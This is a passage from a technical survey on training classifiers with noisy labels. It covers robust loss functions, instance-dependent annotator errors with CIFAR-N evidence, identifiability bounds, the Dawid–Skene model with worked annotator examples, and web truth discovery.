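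When all the scores are equal, cross-entropy has the same slope as this unhinged loss. Networks start training with nearly equal scores, which may partly explain why cross-entropy resists noise at first. The paper also proposes two losses that lie between the unhinged loss and MAE, and reports that they are competitive with earlier robust losses on standard benchmarks.

*Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning* (2025) criticises compromises such as generalized cross-entropy because, like cross-entropy, they give extra weight to labels to which the network assigns low probability, many of which are wrong. The paper measures how much the slope of a loss varies over the range of predictions. The minimum value is 1, at which the loss is symmetric, and the paper proves that lower values give more robustness. For generalized cross-entropy, the size of the slope with respect to p̂ⱼ is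 p̂ⱼ^(q−1), which grows without limit as p̂ⱼ approaches zero.

Xiong Zhou and colleagues generalised the symmetry condition differently, with a class they call asymmetric losses. With these, the best prediction for a mixture of labels is the same as if every label were the most common one. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) notes that symmetric losses are a special case, and that both kinds tolerate noise when correct labels dominate. Asymmetric losses discard the label probabilities by definition, since a 60% majority and a 99% majority must lead to the same prediction.

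### Which goal each loss reaches

The table assumes unlimited data. "Model" means the set of classifiers that training can choose from.

| Loss | Most likely label, symmetric noise | Most likely label, class-conditional noise | Clean probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Yes, if the model can represent η̃ | Only where the errors leave the top label unchanged | No, but T converts its output into η |
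| MAE | Yes, and a limited model gives the same classifier as with clean labels | Guaranteed if every item has a certain class, the model can fit them all and T is diagonally dominant | No, and T cannot help |
| Generalized cross-entropy | Yes, if the model is flexible | Same as cross-entropy | No, but undoing the exponent and then applying T gives η |
| Peer loss | Yes, with two equally common classes | Yes, with two equally common classes and error rates summing to less than one | No, and T cannot help |

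None of these losses recovers the true label of each training item. A classifier trained with peer loss, for example, can correctly accept claims with η = 0.6, but the reverse posterior showed that one such claim is probably false if a cautious rater has rejected it. Replacing recorded labels whenever they differ from a robust classifier's predictions can therefore make the data worse.

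## Errors that depend on the question being asked

Most of the methods described so far assume that raters are equally likely to err on every item in a class. In practice, mistakes cluster on hard items. Zhu, Zhang and Ren (2026), in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, give the example of a blurry X-ray, which gets more wrong diagnoses than a sharp one. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation*, also infer that ambiguous items that look alike tend to receive the same wrong label, because psychological research shows that people tend to give similar-looking items the same label.

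Suppose the cautious raters' 70% acceptance rate for true claims is an average. Two thirds of the true claims are familiar, and raters accept them 90% of the time. The other third are counterintuitive, and raters accept them 30% of the time. The single transition matrix T is then right on average but wrong for every true claim. The correction η = (η̃ − 0.1)/0.6 turns a 30% acceptance rate into a 0.33 probability that the claim is true. The corrected classifier therefore rejects counterintuitive claims that are certainly true, as the uncorrected one did.

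### Evidence from relabelled images

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, measured how far human errors depart from the class-conditional assumption. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to relabel the 50,000 training images in each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The images already had accepted labels, so the researchers could count the mistakes. They rejected only workers whose answers followed a fixed pattern, and did not use the accepted labels to screen anyone.

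The CIFAR-10N dataset has labels from three different workers for each CIFAR-10 image. For CIFAR-100N, one worker labelled each image by choosing one of 20 groups and then a class within it.

| Label set | Labels used | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, Random 1 to 3 | One worker's answer | 17.2%, 18.1%, 17.6% |
| CIFAR-10N, Aggregate | Majority of three, or a random pick if all differ | 9.0% |
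| CIFAR-10N, Worst | A wrong answer wherever any of the three workers gave one | 40.2% |
| CIFAR-100N, groups | One worker's answer | 25.6% |
| CIFAR-100N, classes | One worker's answer | 40.2% |

If the errors had fallen on images at random, about 44% of the CIFAR-10 images would have received at least one wrong label from the three workers. The actual figure was 40.2%, so the errors were concentrated on fewer images.

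Some of this concentration could come from some classes being harder than others, which class-conditional noise allows. Workers often confused trucks with automobiles, and about 20% of the snake and worm images in CIFAR-100 received the other class's label. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the most common label was wrong, so even the average T for CIFAR-100N is not diagonally dominant.

To test whether errors also varied within a class, Wei and colleagues sorted each CIFAR-10 class into five clusters of similar images, using features from a network trained on clean labels. They then counted how often each cluster received each label. If errors depended only on an image's true class, the five clusters of deer, for example, would have the same error rates apart from sampling variation. As a control, they generated artificial labels from the workers' average transition matrix, T.

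The human labels differed from the artificial ones much more than two clusterings of the artificial labels differed from each other. A t-test rejected class-conditional noise with p = 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶. This p-value is probably too small, because the test treats ten repetitions on the same human labels as independent evidence. The differences between clusters are still visible in the plotted error rates.

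The variation within classes also affected training. The table shows accuracy on clean test images after training on human labels, and how many percentage points lower this was than after training on artificial labels with the same average T.

| Method | CIFAR-10N Worst | Shortfall | CIFAR-100N | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected cross-entropy | 77.7 | 9.0 | 55.5 | 1.2 |
| Forward correction | 79.8 | 7.1 | 57.0 | −0.1 |
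| Peer loss | 82.0 | 4.7 | 57.6 | −0.9 |
| DivideMix | 92.6 | 0.3 | 71.1 | 0.7 |

The shortfall on CIFAR-10 was large for every method except DivideMix, but there was almost none on CIFAR-100. The "Worst" set exaggerates human error because it selects a wrong label wherever one exists, but uncorrected training also lost 4.4 points on the majority labels. Networks became highly confident in wrong human labels more readily than in wrong artificial ones. Wei and colleagues attribute this to workers making mistakes on misleading images, where the wrong label is plausible.

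### A benchmark with known causes of error

Human labels can show that errors depend on the image without showing what in the image caused them. Islam and colleagues built a benchmark in which the cause is known. They degraded images with blur, fog, reduced contrast and similar corruptions at three levels of severity, and used the answers of four image classifiers as labels. They did the same for rows of a data table, deleting or altering values and using five classifiers. This gave 90 settings. The labellers are all models, so the benchmark is only an indirect guide to human mistakes.

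In every setting, the errors varied between items of the same class. The variation often grew with severity at first, then levelled off or fell, because the models tend to answer alike once an image is badly degraded.

Islam and colleagues also compared their labels with CIFAR-10H, which has about 51 human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image. Mild fog, frost and brightness changes produced labels closest to the human ones. However, Islam and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison can't show how people would label a badly degraded image, because the human labelers saw the originals.

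Their most useful result is about sample selection. The table shows accuracy after training on the original images, using labels that models gave to either those images or corrupted versions of them.

| Source of the errors | Wrong labels | Uncorrected | Co-teaching | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable models, original images | 47.8% | 63.3 | 65.8 | 57.8 |
| Low contrast | 47.3% | 59.1 | 42.8 | 45.2 |
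| Random pixel noise | 49.2% | 60.6 | 44.9 | 45.8 |
| Pixelation | 58.2% | 46.5 | 27.1 | 37.0 |

With about the same share of wrong labels, Co-teaching lost more than 20 points when the errors came from low contrast or pixel noise, while uncorrected training lost about three or four. The corruptions drew images of many classes towards a single label. Pixel noise, for example, raised the share of images labelled "frog" by 22 percentage points, and only 24% of the images with that label were frogs. These regular errors are easy to learn, so the low-loss test that Co-teaching and DivideMix rely on fails to catch them.

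Islam and colleagues also suggest that a wrong label may fit the corrupted image. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Co-teaching did about as badly with pixel noise when it trained on the original images (44.9%) as on the corrupted ones (44.7%).

### Why the labels do not determine the error rates

When error rates vary by item, the transition matrix becomes a function T(x). With two classes, the relation between the clean and noisy posteriors is

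η̃(x) = (1 − ρ₊(x) − ρ₋(x)) η(x) + ρ₋(x),

where ρ₊(x) and ρ₋(x) are the error rates on true and false claims that look like x. The labels determine the left side, which is one number per claim, but the right side has three unknowns. An acceptance rate of 46% fits a claim with η = 0.6 and the cautious raters' average error rates. It also fits a certainly true claim that 54% of raters wrongly reject, and a certainly false one that 46% wrongly accept.

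Anchor points don't solve the problem when errors depend on the question. Under class-conditional noise, the acceptance rate for one certainly true claim is the rate for all true claims, but here it is the rate only for claims like that one. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) proves that even when anchor points exist, some error proportional to the average noise rate remains in the worst case.

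Collecting several labels per item sometimes helps. Suppose independent raters with the same error rates judge the same claim. There are three unknowns: the chance that the claim is true and the raters' two error rates. Two labels give only two numbers, the chance that both raters accept the claim and the chance that they disagree. A third label adds a third number. *InstanT* (2023) gives a proof that three informative labels are necessary and sufficient to identify T(x).

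The proof treats the true label as a hidden variable that can take either value. If a claim is certainly true and 30% of raters accept it, collecting more labels only makes the estimate of that 30% more precise. A certainly false claim that 30% of raters accept would produce the same evidence.

### What further assumptions make possible

*Learning with Bounded Instance- and Label-dependent Label Noise* (2017) assumes that error rates have an upper limit, ρmax. According to *Estimating Instance-dependent Bayes-label Transition Matrix using a Deep Neural Network* (2021), a label is the most likely true one if its share of the annotators' answers exceeds (1 + ρmax)/2. With two classes, this follows from the equation above, provided the two error rates sum to less than one. If η is at most 1/2, η̃ is at most (1 − ρ₊ + ρ₋)/2, which cannot exceed the threshold.

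If raters err at most 30% of the time on every claim, a claim is probably true when more than 65% of raters accept it and probably false when fewer than 35% do. The claim with 46% acceptance remains undecided. If the limit is raised to 50%, the upper threshold becomes 75%, which no claim reaches under the cautious raters' average rates.

The rule can also assign wrong labels with high confidence. Raters reject the counterintuitive true claims 70% of the time, which exceeds the 30% limit, so the rule labels those claims "false". It also leaves out the contested claims, but the paper's theorem requires the selected items to cover the same range as the full data. The method therefore adds some expert-cleaned examples, according to Im and Grigas.

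Cheng and colleagues assume that similar items have similar error rates. They add a penalty to the training loss when two neighbouring items with the same recorded label have very different T(x). This lets the model pool evidence across similar items, but it does not determine the overall level of the error rates. Any constant T satisfies the assumption, so the cautious raters and the perfect raters of the earlier example both remain possible. To choose between them, the method starts from examples selected with the bounded-rate rule, so it also has that rule's weaknesses.

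Yao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model*, consider data in which an item's true class causes its appearance. In a photograph of a house number, for example, the digit on the plate determines much of the image. Images of the same digit should then form a cluster that a model can find without any labels. These clusters limit the possible explanations of the noisy labels.

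The method uses examples whose labels seem reliable to identify which class each cluster represents, because clustering alone does not determine this. It also depends on the clusters matching the classes. Claims might instead cluster by topic or style, in which case a claim's cluster would be little evidence of whether it is true.

Zhu, Zhang and Ren estimate the error rates ρ₊(x) and ρ₋(x) from a small expert-checked sample, and η̃ from the large noisy dataset. They then compare each item's η̃ with its own cut-off, (1 − ρ₊(x) + ρ₋(x))/2, with a margin for estimation error. Items near the cut-off either go to experts or receive provisional labels that change during training.

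Their method requires ρ₊(x) + ρ₋(x) to be below one for every item. This condition can hold even when most raters are wrong. Suppose 30% of raters accept a counterintuitive claim that is true, and 10% accept a similar claim that is false. The cut-off is then 0.2, so the classifier correctly accepts the true claim. The condition fails for popular misconceptions, where raters accept false claims more readily than similar true ones.

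### Relative signal strength

Since T(x) is so hard to estimate, Zhu and colleagues measure instead how much of the difference between the leading class and the others survives in the annotators' answers. They call this quantity relative signal strength:

M(x) = minⱼ (maxᵢ η̃ᵢ − η̃ⱼ) / (maxᵢ ηᵢ − ηⱼ),

where 0/0 counts as infinity. For each class j, the numerator is the gap between j and the annotators' most common answer, and the denominator is the gap between j and the most likely true class. The signal is the smallest of these ratios. It is zero when the annotators' most common answer is not the most likely true one.

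With two classes, the formula becomes (η̃ − 1/2)/(η − 1/2), or zero if this ratio is negative. The table shows its values for the cautious raters, using their average error rates for every claim.

| Probability the claim is true (η) | Share answering "true" (η̃) | Signal strength |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| 0.4 | 0.34 | 1.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.46 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.52 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
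| 1 | 0.70 | 0.4 |

For the claim with η = 0.6, the ratio is negative (−0.04/0.1 = −0.4), so the signal is zero. For η = 0.9, it is 0.14/0.4 = 0.35. A value above 1, as at η = 0.4, means that the raters favour the correct answer more strongly than the true probability warrants.

A classifier's excess error against the noisy labels equals its excess error against the truth multiplied by the signal strength. For a claim with η = 0.9, rejecting it is wrong 90% of the time and accepting it is wrong 10% of the time, so rejecting it adds 0.8 to the true error rate on that claim. With a signal strength of 0.35, raters accept the claim 64% of the time, so rejecting it adds only 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28 to the error rate against their labels, which is 0.35 × 0.8. When the signal is weak, a classifier can therefore match the noisy labels almost as well as possible and still make many mistakes about the truth.

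### The lower and upper bounds

Suppose a learner knows only that at most a share ε of items has a signal of κ or less. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for any learning method, there is a problem of this kind in which its expected error rate exceeds the best possible one by at least

ε(K − 1)/K, plus a term of order 1/(κ√n),

where K is the number of classes and n is the number of labels. Only the second term shrinks with more data. In the problems behind the proof, the weak items all have zero signal, so ε is the share of items on which the annotators' most common answer is wrong.

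The first term is the error from guessing on such items, where the learner cannot tell from the labels which class is correct. A random guess is wrong with probability (K − 1)/K, while a classifier that knew the truth would be right. If the annotators' most common answer is wrong on 10% of items, the excess error is at least 5 percentage points with two classes and 9 with ten.

The simplest method, which treats the noisy labels as correct and picks the classifier that disagrees with the fewest of them, nearly attains this bound. Its expected excess error is at most ε plus a term that shrinks at nearly the same rate, provided the set of available classifiers includes the best one for the noisy labels. With ten classes, ε = 10% and unlimited data, the lower bound is 9 percentage points and the upper bound for this method is 10. The gap exists because the proof of the lower bound assumes the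 learner knows which items are weak.

Im and Grigas reached a similar conclusion for two classes, but their upper bound depends on the error rates. For a classifier that minimises the number of errors, the excess error is at most three times the largest sum of the two error rates on any item, plus a term that shrinks with more data. For the cautious raters' average rates, this gives 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, which is uninformative because it exceeds 100%. Zhu and colleagues' bound can be much tighter because it depends on how often the most common answer is wrong.

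### What the worst case leaves open

The lower bound does not apply to every problem. If η is spread evenly from 0 to 1 under the cautious raters' average rates, a sixth of the claims have zero signal, and the worst-case excess error is 8.3 points. The classifier that ignores the noise has an excess error of only 2.8 points, as calculated earlier, because each mistake on these claims adds little excess error. In the worst case, the true labels of the misleading items are certain, so each mistake adds the full amount of excess error.

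The bound also applies to a learner who has no further information about the errors, so it does not contradict the consistency theorems for loss correction, which assume that T is known and constant. Someone who checks a random sample of the cautious raters' answers can recover the 2.8 points. If the errors on some questions follow no known pattern, no adjustment to the training loss can be relied on to do better than ignoring the errors.

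The upper bound also applies only to a method that counts disagreements within a limited set of classifiers. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a large neural network trained directly on noisy labels often does much worse than specialised methods, because it memorises the errors.

To avoid this, they extract image features without using the noisy labels, then train only a linear classifier on those labels. Their best features came from DINOv2, a large image model trained without labels. The table compares their approach with DivideMix and with ProMix, the strongest earlier method on the CIFAR-N leaderboard as of May 2024. Feng and colleagues later used the same approach with forward correction.

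| Method | Aggregate | Random 1 | Worst | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on DINOv2 features | 98.7 | 98.8 | 95.7 | 83.2 |
| ProMix | 97.7 | 97.4 | 96.3 | 73.8 |
| DivideMix | 95.0 | 95.2 | 92.6 | 71.1 |

The linear classifier came first on five of the six label sets, and ProMix kept its lead on "Worst". Much of the linear classifier's advantage probably comes from the quality of DINOv2's features rather than from how the classifier treats the noise. In other tests by Zhu and colleagues, weaker features gave lower accuracy at every noise level, but accuracy still fell only slightly as noise increased.

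They also estimated the signal strength of the "Worst" labels by comparing a classifier trained on clean labels with one trained on noisy labels. Although 40.2% of these labels are wrong, they conjecture that the most common answer is wrong on at most 4% of images. This would explain how training that ignores the noise can reach 95.7% accuracy.

### Errors and legitimate disagreement

The calculations so far assume that each item has one correct label. But Wei and colleagues point out that some CIFAR-100 images show both a man and the flatfish he is holding. The official label is "flatfish", and workers often answered "man". The 40.2% error rate for CIFAR-100N therefore includes some answers that are not really mistakes.

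Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that researchers too often treat variation between annotators as noise. Besides mistakes, she names disagreement, subjectivity and multiple plausible answers as sources of variation. Combining the answers into one label hides this variation, so she also lists public datasets that keep the individual answers.

Suppose that 46% of annotators answer "yes" to a question. The meaning of η, and whether a correction is justified, depends on the kind of question:

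- If the question is whether a blurred animal is a cat, it has a correct answer that the image does not fully reveal. Here η is the share of cats among animals that look like this one, and correcting for annotators' errors makes sense.
- If the image shows both a man and a fish, the question is incomplete. Either the instructions must say which object counts, or the data must allow two correct labels. In the second case each label needs its own probability, and these need not sum to one.
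- If the question is whether a joke is funny, there may be no correct answer apart from people's reactions. One could define η as the share of some population that would say yes. If the annotators are a random sample of that population and answer honestly, η̃ already equals η.

Applying the cautious raters' correction to the third question would turn 46% into 60%, a majority that does not exist. The labels alone can't prevent this mistake. CIFAR-10H has roughly 51 labels per image, enough to estimate η̃ to within about 0.07 (one standard error), but a 46% share looks the same in all three cases.

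η therefore has no definite meaning until someone decides what makes an answer correct. For a factual claim, the standard is whether the claim is true. For contested categories, it may be a written rule or the decision of an expert panel, as in Chew and Williams's approach. With a panel, η is the probability that the panel would choose each label.

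## Inferring annotators' reliability from their agreement

Most methods so far describe all annotators with a single T, as though every label came from the same average person. Many datasets also record who gave each label, and several people often label the same item. Comparing their answers lets us estimate each person's reliability without knowing any correct answer, because someone who usually agrees with careful annotators is probably careful too. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene turned this idea into a statistical model in 1979, and most later methods build on it. The model's weakness is that people also agree when they copy each other or share a misconception.

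### The Dawid–Skene model

The model gives each annotator m a separate transition matrix T⁽ᵐ⁾ and treats the true label of each item as a hidden variable. It also assumes that annotators err independently once the true class is fixed. If a claim is true, the fact that one rater rejected it tells us nothing about whether another rater did. Write Pₘ(j | i) for the entry of T⁽ᵐ⁾ in row i and column j, and pᵢ for the share of items in class i. The probability that an item belongs to class i, given the answers j₁, j₂, …, is then proportional to

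pᵢ · P₁(j₁ | i) · P₂(j₂ | i) · …

Suppose Ana is right about 90% of claims, Ben about 80% and Cara about 70%. Half the claims are true, and each person errs equally often on true and false ones. Ana accepts a claim, and Ben and Cara reject it. The probability of these three answers is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054 if the claim is true and 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056 if it is false. Since true and false claims are equally common, the claim has a 49% chance of being true. If Cara were right only 60% of the time, Ana's answer would outweigh the other two.

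### Solving for the accuracies

This formula requires the annotators' accuracies, which in this example we can find from their agreement alone. The agreement score of two annotators is the share of claims on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. If their accuracies are a and b, then by independence the score is (2a − 1)(2b − 1).

| Pair | Share of claims on which they agree | Agreement score |
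|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Ana and Cara | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Ben and Cara | 0.62 | 0.24 |

Multiplying Ana's two scores and dividing by the third cancels Ben and Cara:

(2a − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.

So 2a − 1 = 0.8 and Ana's accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives squares of 0.36 for Ben and 0.16 for Cara, so their accuracies are 80% and 70%.

The square root could also be −0.8. In that case Ana is right only 10% of the time, Ben 20% and Cara 30%, and every claim has the opposite truth value. This explanation predicts exactly the same answers, so no number of labels can rule it out. Choosing between the two requires an assumption, usually that the annotators are right more often than not.

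### Fitting the model by expectation–maximisation

Real annotators make different errors on different classes and label different subsets of the items, so there is seldom such a simple formula. Dawid and Skene fitted their model with expectation–maximisation (EM), which alternates between two steps:

1. Given the current error rates, compute the probability of each true label for every item, using the product above.
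2. Given these probabilities, re-estimate each annotator's error rates and the class shares by counting, with each item counted towards each class in proportion to its probability.

A common way to start is to treat the majority answer as correct. With unlimited claims, Ana agrees with the majority 89% of the time, Ben 85% and Cara 77%. These first estimates are too high for Ben and Cara, because each person's own vote helps decide the majority. The next round gives 88%, 82% and 72%, and further rounds approach the correct values.

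EM never makes the observed labels less probable under the model from one round to the next, but it can stop at a solution that is only locally optimal. If it starts by assuming that every annotator is usually wrong, it reaches the reversed solution. Ibrahim and Fu (2021), in *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, note that nobody understood at the time whether the 1979 algorithm would converge to the right parameters, or whether the labels determined those parameters at all.

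### How many labels each item needs

The example needed three annotators because Ana and Ben alone would give only one score, 0.48. That score also fits two annotators who are each right 85% of the time, or one who is always right and one who is right 74% of the time. The same problem arises in general, so the table compares the number of independent quantities that the labels reveal with the number of unknown error rates and class shares.

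| Classes | Two annotators: known | Two annotators: unknown | Three annotators: known | Three annotators: unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 8 | 14 | 26 | 20 |
| 10 | 99 | 189 | 999 | 279 |

Having enough equations does not guarantee a unique solution, but a theorem that Joseph Kruskal published in 1977 gives a sufficient condition. Define an annotator's Kruskal rank r as the largest number such that any r rows of their T are linearly independent. If every class occurs and three annotators with K classes satisfy

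r₁ + r₂ + r₃ ≥ 2K + 2,

then the distribution of their joint answers determines all three matrices and the class shares, apart from the names of the classes. The reversed solution in the example is such a renaming, with "true" and "false" exchanged.

An annotator with an invertible T has r = K, so three such annotators always meet the condition. With two classes the sum must reach 6, which requires all three annotators to respond differently to true and false claims. With ten classes it must reach 22. Two annotators with invertible matrices contribute 20, so the third needs only r = 2, which it has if no two rows of its matrix are identical.

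Counting triples takes a lot of data, because ten classes give 1,000 possible combinations of three answers but only 100 combinations of two. Ibrahim and Fu therefore combine the pairwise counts of many annotators. Their method requires the annotators' matrices, stacked together, to be sufficiently scattered, the same condition that volume minimisation places on the items' clean posteriors. In practice, this requires something close to a specialist for every class, someone who rarely gives that label to items of other classes. An earlier pairwise method needed two separate groups that each contained specialists for all classes.

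With two classes, the condition requires one annotator who never accepts a false claim and one who never rejects a true one. Ana, Ben and Cara do not meet it. Their pairwise scores were enough to infer their reliability only because the example assumed balanced classes and symmetric errors.

### Similar items as extra annotators

Most large datasets have only one label per item. *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhu, Song and Liu, 2021) uses the labels of similar items in place of repeated labels. It assumes that an item and its two nearest neighbours, measured by a network's internal features, belong to the same true class. Their three labels can then be treated as independent labels for one item from annotators with the same T.

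If half of all claims are true, the cautious raters of the running example, with acceptance rates of 70% and 10%, accept 40% of claims overall. They accept both claims of a neighbouring pair 25% of the time, since 0.5 × 0.7² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.25, and all three claims of a triple 17.2% of the time. To recover the two acceptance rates, find the quadratic z² = c₁z − c₀ that both satisfy. Averaging this equation over the claims, and then averaging it again after multiplying by z, gives

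0.25 = 0.4c₁ − c₀ and 0.172 = 0.25c₁ − 0.4c₀.

The solution is c₁ = 0.8 and c₀ = 0.07, so the roots of the quadratic are 0.7 and 0.1. Perfect raters would also fit the single labels, but they would accept pairs and triples as often as single claims, which doesn't match the neighbours' labels. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for any number of classes, the shares of single labels, pairs and triples determine T uniquely if T is invertible and diagonally dominant. Diagonal dominance excludes the reversed solution.

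The method then needs only counting and a small optimisation, and it uses every item instead of a few extreme ones. Its accuracy depends on whether neighbours share a class. With features from a network trained on clean labels, more than 99.8% of triples shared a class on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With features from a network that had memorised labels with 40% instance-dependent noise, about 80% did on CIFAR-10 and 68% on CIFAR-100.

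Zhu and colleagues used their estimate of T for forward correction. On CIFAR-100 with 60% instance-dependent noise, this reached 53.0% accuracy, compared with 27.4% for forward correction with the earlier estimator. On Clothing1M, the accuracies were 73.4% and 70.8%. All of these were measured at the best epoch on clean test data, so they overstate every method's performance. The new method also started from features of a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, which may explain part of its lead.

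Estimating a separate matrix T for each neighbourhood allows for errors that vary between items. On CIFAR-10 with 60% noise, this raised accuracy from 70.7% to 77.4%. On CIFAR-100 it lowered accuracy from 53.0% to 49.8%, because each neighbourhood has too few labels to estimate the 10,000 entries of its matrix.

Neighbours share a class only if an item's features determine its class. Suppose that claims have values of η spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that claims with the same η look alike but are independently true or false. The cautious raters would accept both claims in 19% of pairs and all three in 10% of triples, and the same equations would give acceptance rates of 57% for true claims and 23% for false ones. Correcting with these rates would change an η of 0.6 to 0.67 and treat every claim with η above 0.79 as certainly true.

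Written claims could be worse still, because a sentence and its negation share most of their words and may be near neighbours with opposite truth values. *Beyond Images* (2022) does not remove this difficulty, but it does address tasks with lower-quality features, which it notes also make anchor points hard to find.

### Training a classifier together with the annotators' matrices

The original Dawid–Skene model ignores what the items look like. Later methods train a classifier at the same time as they estimate each annotator's matrix. They use the forward-corrected loss, but with each person's own matrix. When annotator m gives label j, the loss is

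−log (T⁽ᵐ⁾ᵀ p̂(x))ⱼ.

All annotators share the same p̂, and training adjusts the classifier and the matrices together. Filipe Rodrigues and Francisco Pereira's 2018 version, the crowd layer, became a standard benchmark.

As with a single T, many combinations of p̂ and the matrices can predict the same labels. Ibrahim, Nguyen and Fu (2023), in *Deep Learning from Crowdsourced Labels*, give conditions under which minimising this loss provably recovers the right combination, again up to renaming the classes. Their first theorem applies to a finite number of labels and mainly assumes that each class has a near-anchor point and a near-specialist, an annotator who gives that class's label to nearly all of its items and to almost no others. With two classes, such an annotator labels nearly every item correctly.

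Their later theorems assume unlimited data and relax these requirements. No specialists are needed if the items' clean posteriors are sufficiently scattered and training picks, among the best-fitting solutions, the one whose predictions are most spread out. Alternatively, the annotators' matrices can be sufficiently scattered instead of the items' posteriors. For true and false claims, the first option requires anchor points and the second requires annotators who never make one of the two kinds of error.

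None of these theorems requires the annotators to err independently, which the paper calls surprising. Each term of the loss involves one label from one person, so the rate at which two people agree doesn't affect it. Annotators can therefore copy each other without harm, provided that each person's error rates are the same for every item in a class. A misconception about particular claims violates that condition even when nobody copies.

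Ibrahim and colleagues tested their methods on photographs (LabelMe, 59 annotators) and music clips (44 annotators) labelled by paid workers. The table shows accuracy on test data.

| Method | LabelMe | Music |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, then train a classifier | 79.6 | 63.4 |
| Dawid–Skene with EM, then train a classifier | 78.3 | 64.7 |
| Joint training | 80.4 | 65.9 |
| Joint training that favours spread-out predictions | 85.9 | 67.1 |
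| Joint training that favours spread-out annotator matrices | 81.6 | 66.5 |

A different method that alternates between EM and retraining the classifier did best on the music data, with 69.0%. Joint training can do worse than a majority vote when its conditions fail. In a test on MNIST, five weak programs each labelled about a tenth of 10,000 digits, and there were probably no specialists among them. Plain joint training reached 60.3%, a majority vote 83.1%, and the version of joint training that favours spread-out predictions 87.2%.

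Letting the error rates depend on both the annotator and the item would be more realistic, but there would then be far more unknowns than labels. Li, Xia and colleagues (2023) calculate in *Transferring Annotator- and Instance-dependent Transition Matrix for Learning from Crowds* that labelling each of 50,000 images three times, with ten classes, would give 150,000 labels and at least 15 million unknowns. They reduce the problem by assuming that similar annotators make similar mistakes.

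### When annotators copy each other

Suppose Ben is right 80% of the time and Dan copies all of his answers. Ana, who is right 90% of the time, works independently. Ben and Dan always agree, so their agreement score is 1, and each of them has a score of 0.48 with Ana. The earlier calculation gives

For Ben and Dan, (2b − 1)² = 1 × 0.48 / 0.48 = 1, and for Ana, (2a − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.48 / 1 = 0.23.

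The method rates Ben and Dan as perfect and Ana as right 74% of the time. It then uses Ben's answer for every claim and is right 80% of the time, although Ana alone would have been right 90% of the time. More claims would make these mistaken ratings more precise but wouldn't correct them.

Occasional copying is enough to reverse the ranking. If Dan copies Ben on half the claims and otherwise judges independently with the same accuracy, his score with Ben is 0.68. Ben and Dan then appear to be 91% accurate and Ana 79%. Ana falls below the other two once Dan copies more than about 19% of the time.

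Three annotators always fit the model in this example, so the fit can't reveal the problem, but adding a fourth annotator can. Suppose the fourth, Cara, is right 70% of the time and works independently. If all four were independent, the score of Ben and Dan times the score of Ana and Cara would equal the score of Ben and Ana times the score of Dan and Cara. The first product is 1 × 0.32 = 0.32 and the second is 0.48 × 0.24, or about 0.12, so some pair must be dependent.

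We still cannot tell from the labels which pair it is. Ben and Dan may copy each other, or they may both be perfect while Ana and Cara, with accuracies of 74% and 62%, tend to make the same mistakes. Both explanations predict the same answers on every claim. With more independent annotators, the second explanation requires many coincidences and the first only one. But preferring the simpler explanation is an assumption, and it fails if most annotators draw on the same mistaken source.

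Claims that are hard for every annotator have a similar effect, even if the annotators have no contact. Suppose three raters are each right about 90% of familiar claims and 30% of counterintuitive ones, and two thirds of the claims are familiar. Their real accuracy is 70%. Their agreement score is 0.64 on familiar claims and 0.16 on counterintuitive ones, or 0.48 on average, so the model estimates that each is right 85% of the time. All three reject a true counterintuitive claim about a third of the time, and the model then assigns a probability of more than 99% to the claim being false.

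### Estimating the accuracy of websites

The same reasoning applies to sources of information, where data management researchers call it truth discovery or data fusion. A source is accurate if its facts are correct, and a fact is probably correct if accurate sources give it. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015), a paper from Google, applied this idea to the web and defined a source's accuracy as the probability that a value it gives for a fact is correct.

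Their data came from 16 programs that extract facts from web pages as triples, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA). These programs make many more mistakes than the pages do, so a method that ignores extraction errors can wrongly rate a good page as unreliable. Dong and colleagues illustrate this with eight pages and five extraction programs. Four pages state that Obama is American, two state that he is Kenyan, and two do not mention his nationality. Because of extraction errors, the programs produce 12 extractions of "USA" and 12 of "Kenya", so the two answers appear tied.

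Their model therefore has two hidden layers, one for whether a page really states a value and one for which value is true. A page with accuracy A states the true value with probability A and each of n false values with probability (1 − A)/n. Each extraction program has one probability of reporting a value that the page states and another of reporting a value that it does not. An iterative procedure similar to EM estimates what the pages state, which values are true, how accurate the pages are and how reliable the programs are. In the example, the model rates programs that usually agree with each other as more reliable, so it treats most of the extra "Kenya" extractions as program errors.

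Dong and colleagues applied the model to 2.8 billion triples from more than two billion pages. They checked the results against Freebase, a large public database of facts. They counted a triple as true if Freebase contained it, and as false if Freebase had a different value for the same fact. They also counted impossible triples as false, such as an athlete who weighs over 1,000 pounds. In the table, lower squared error is better, and a higher area under the precision–recall curve means the method ranks true triples further above false ones.

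| Model | Starting accuracies | Squared error | Area under curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | Same default for all sources | 0.131 | 0.454 |
| Two layers | Same default for all sources | 0.105 | 0.439 |
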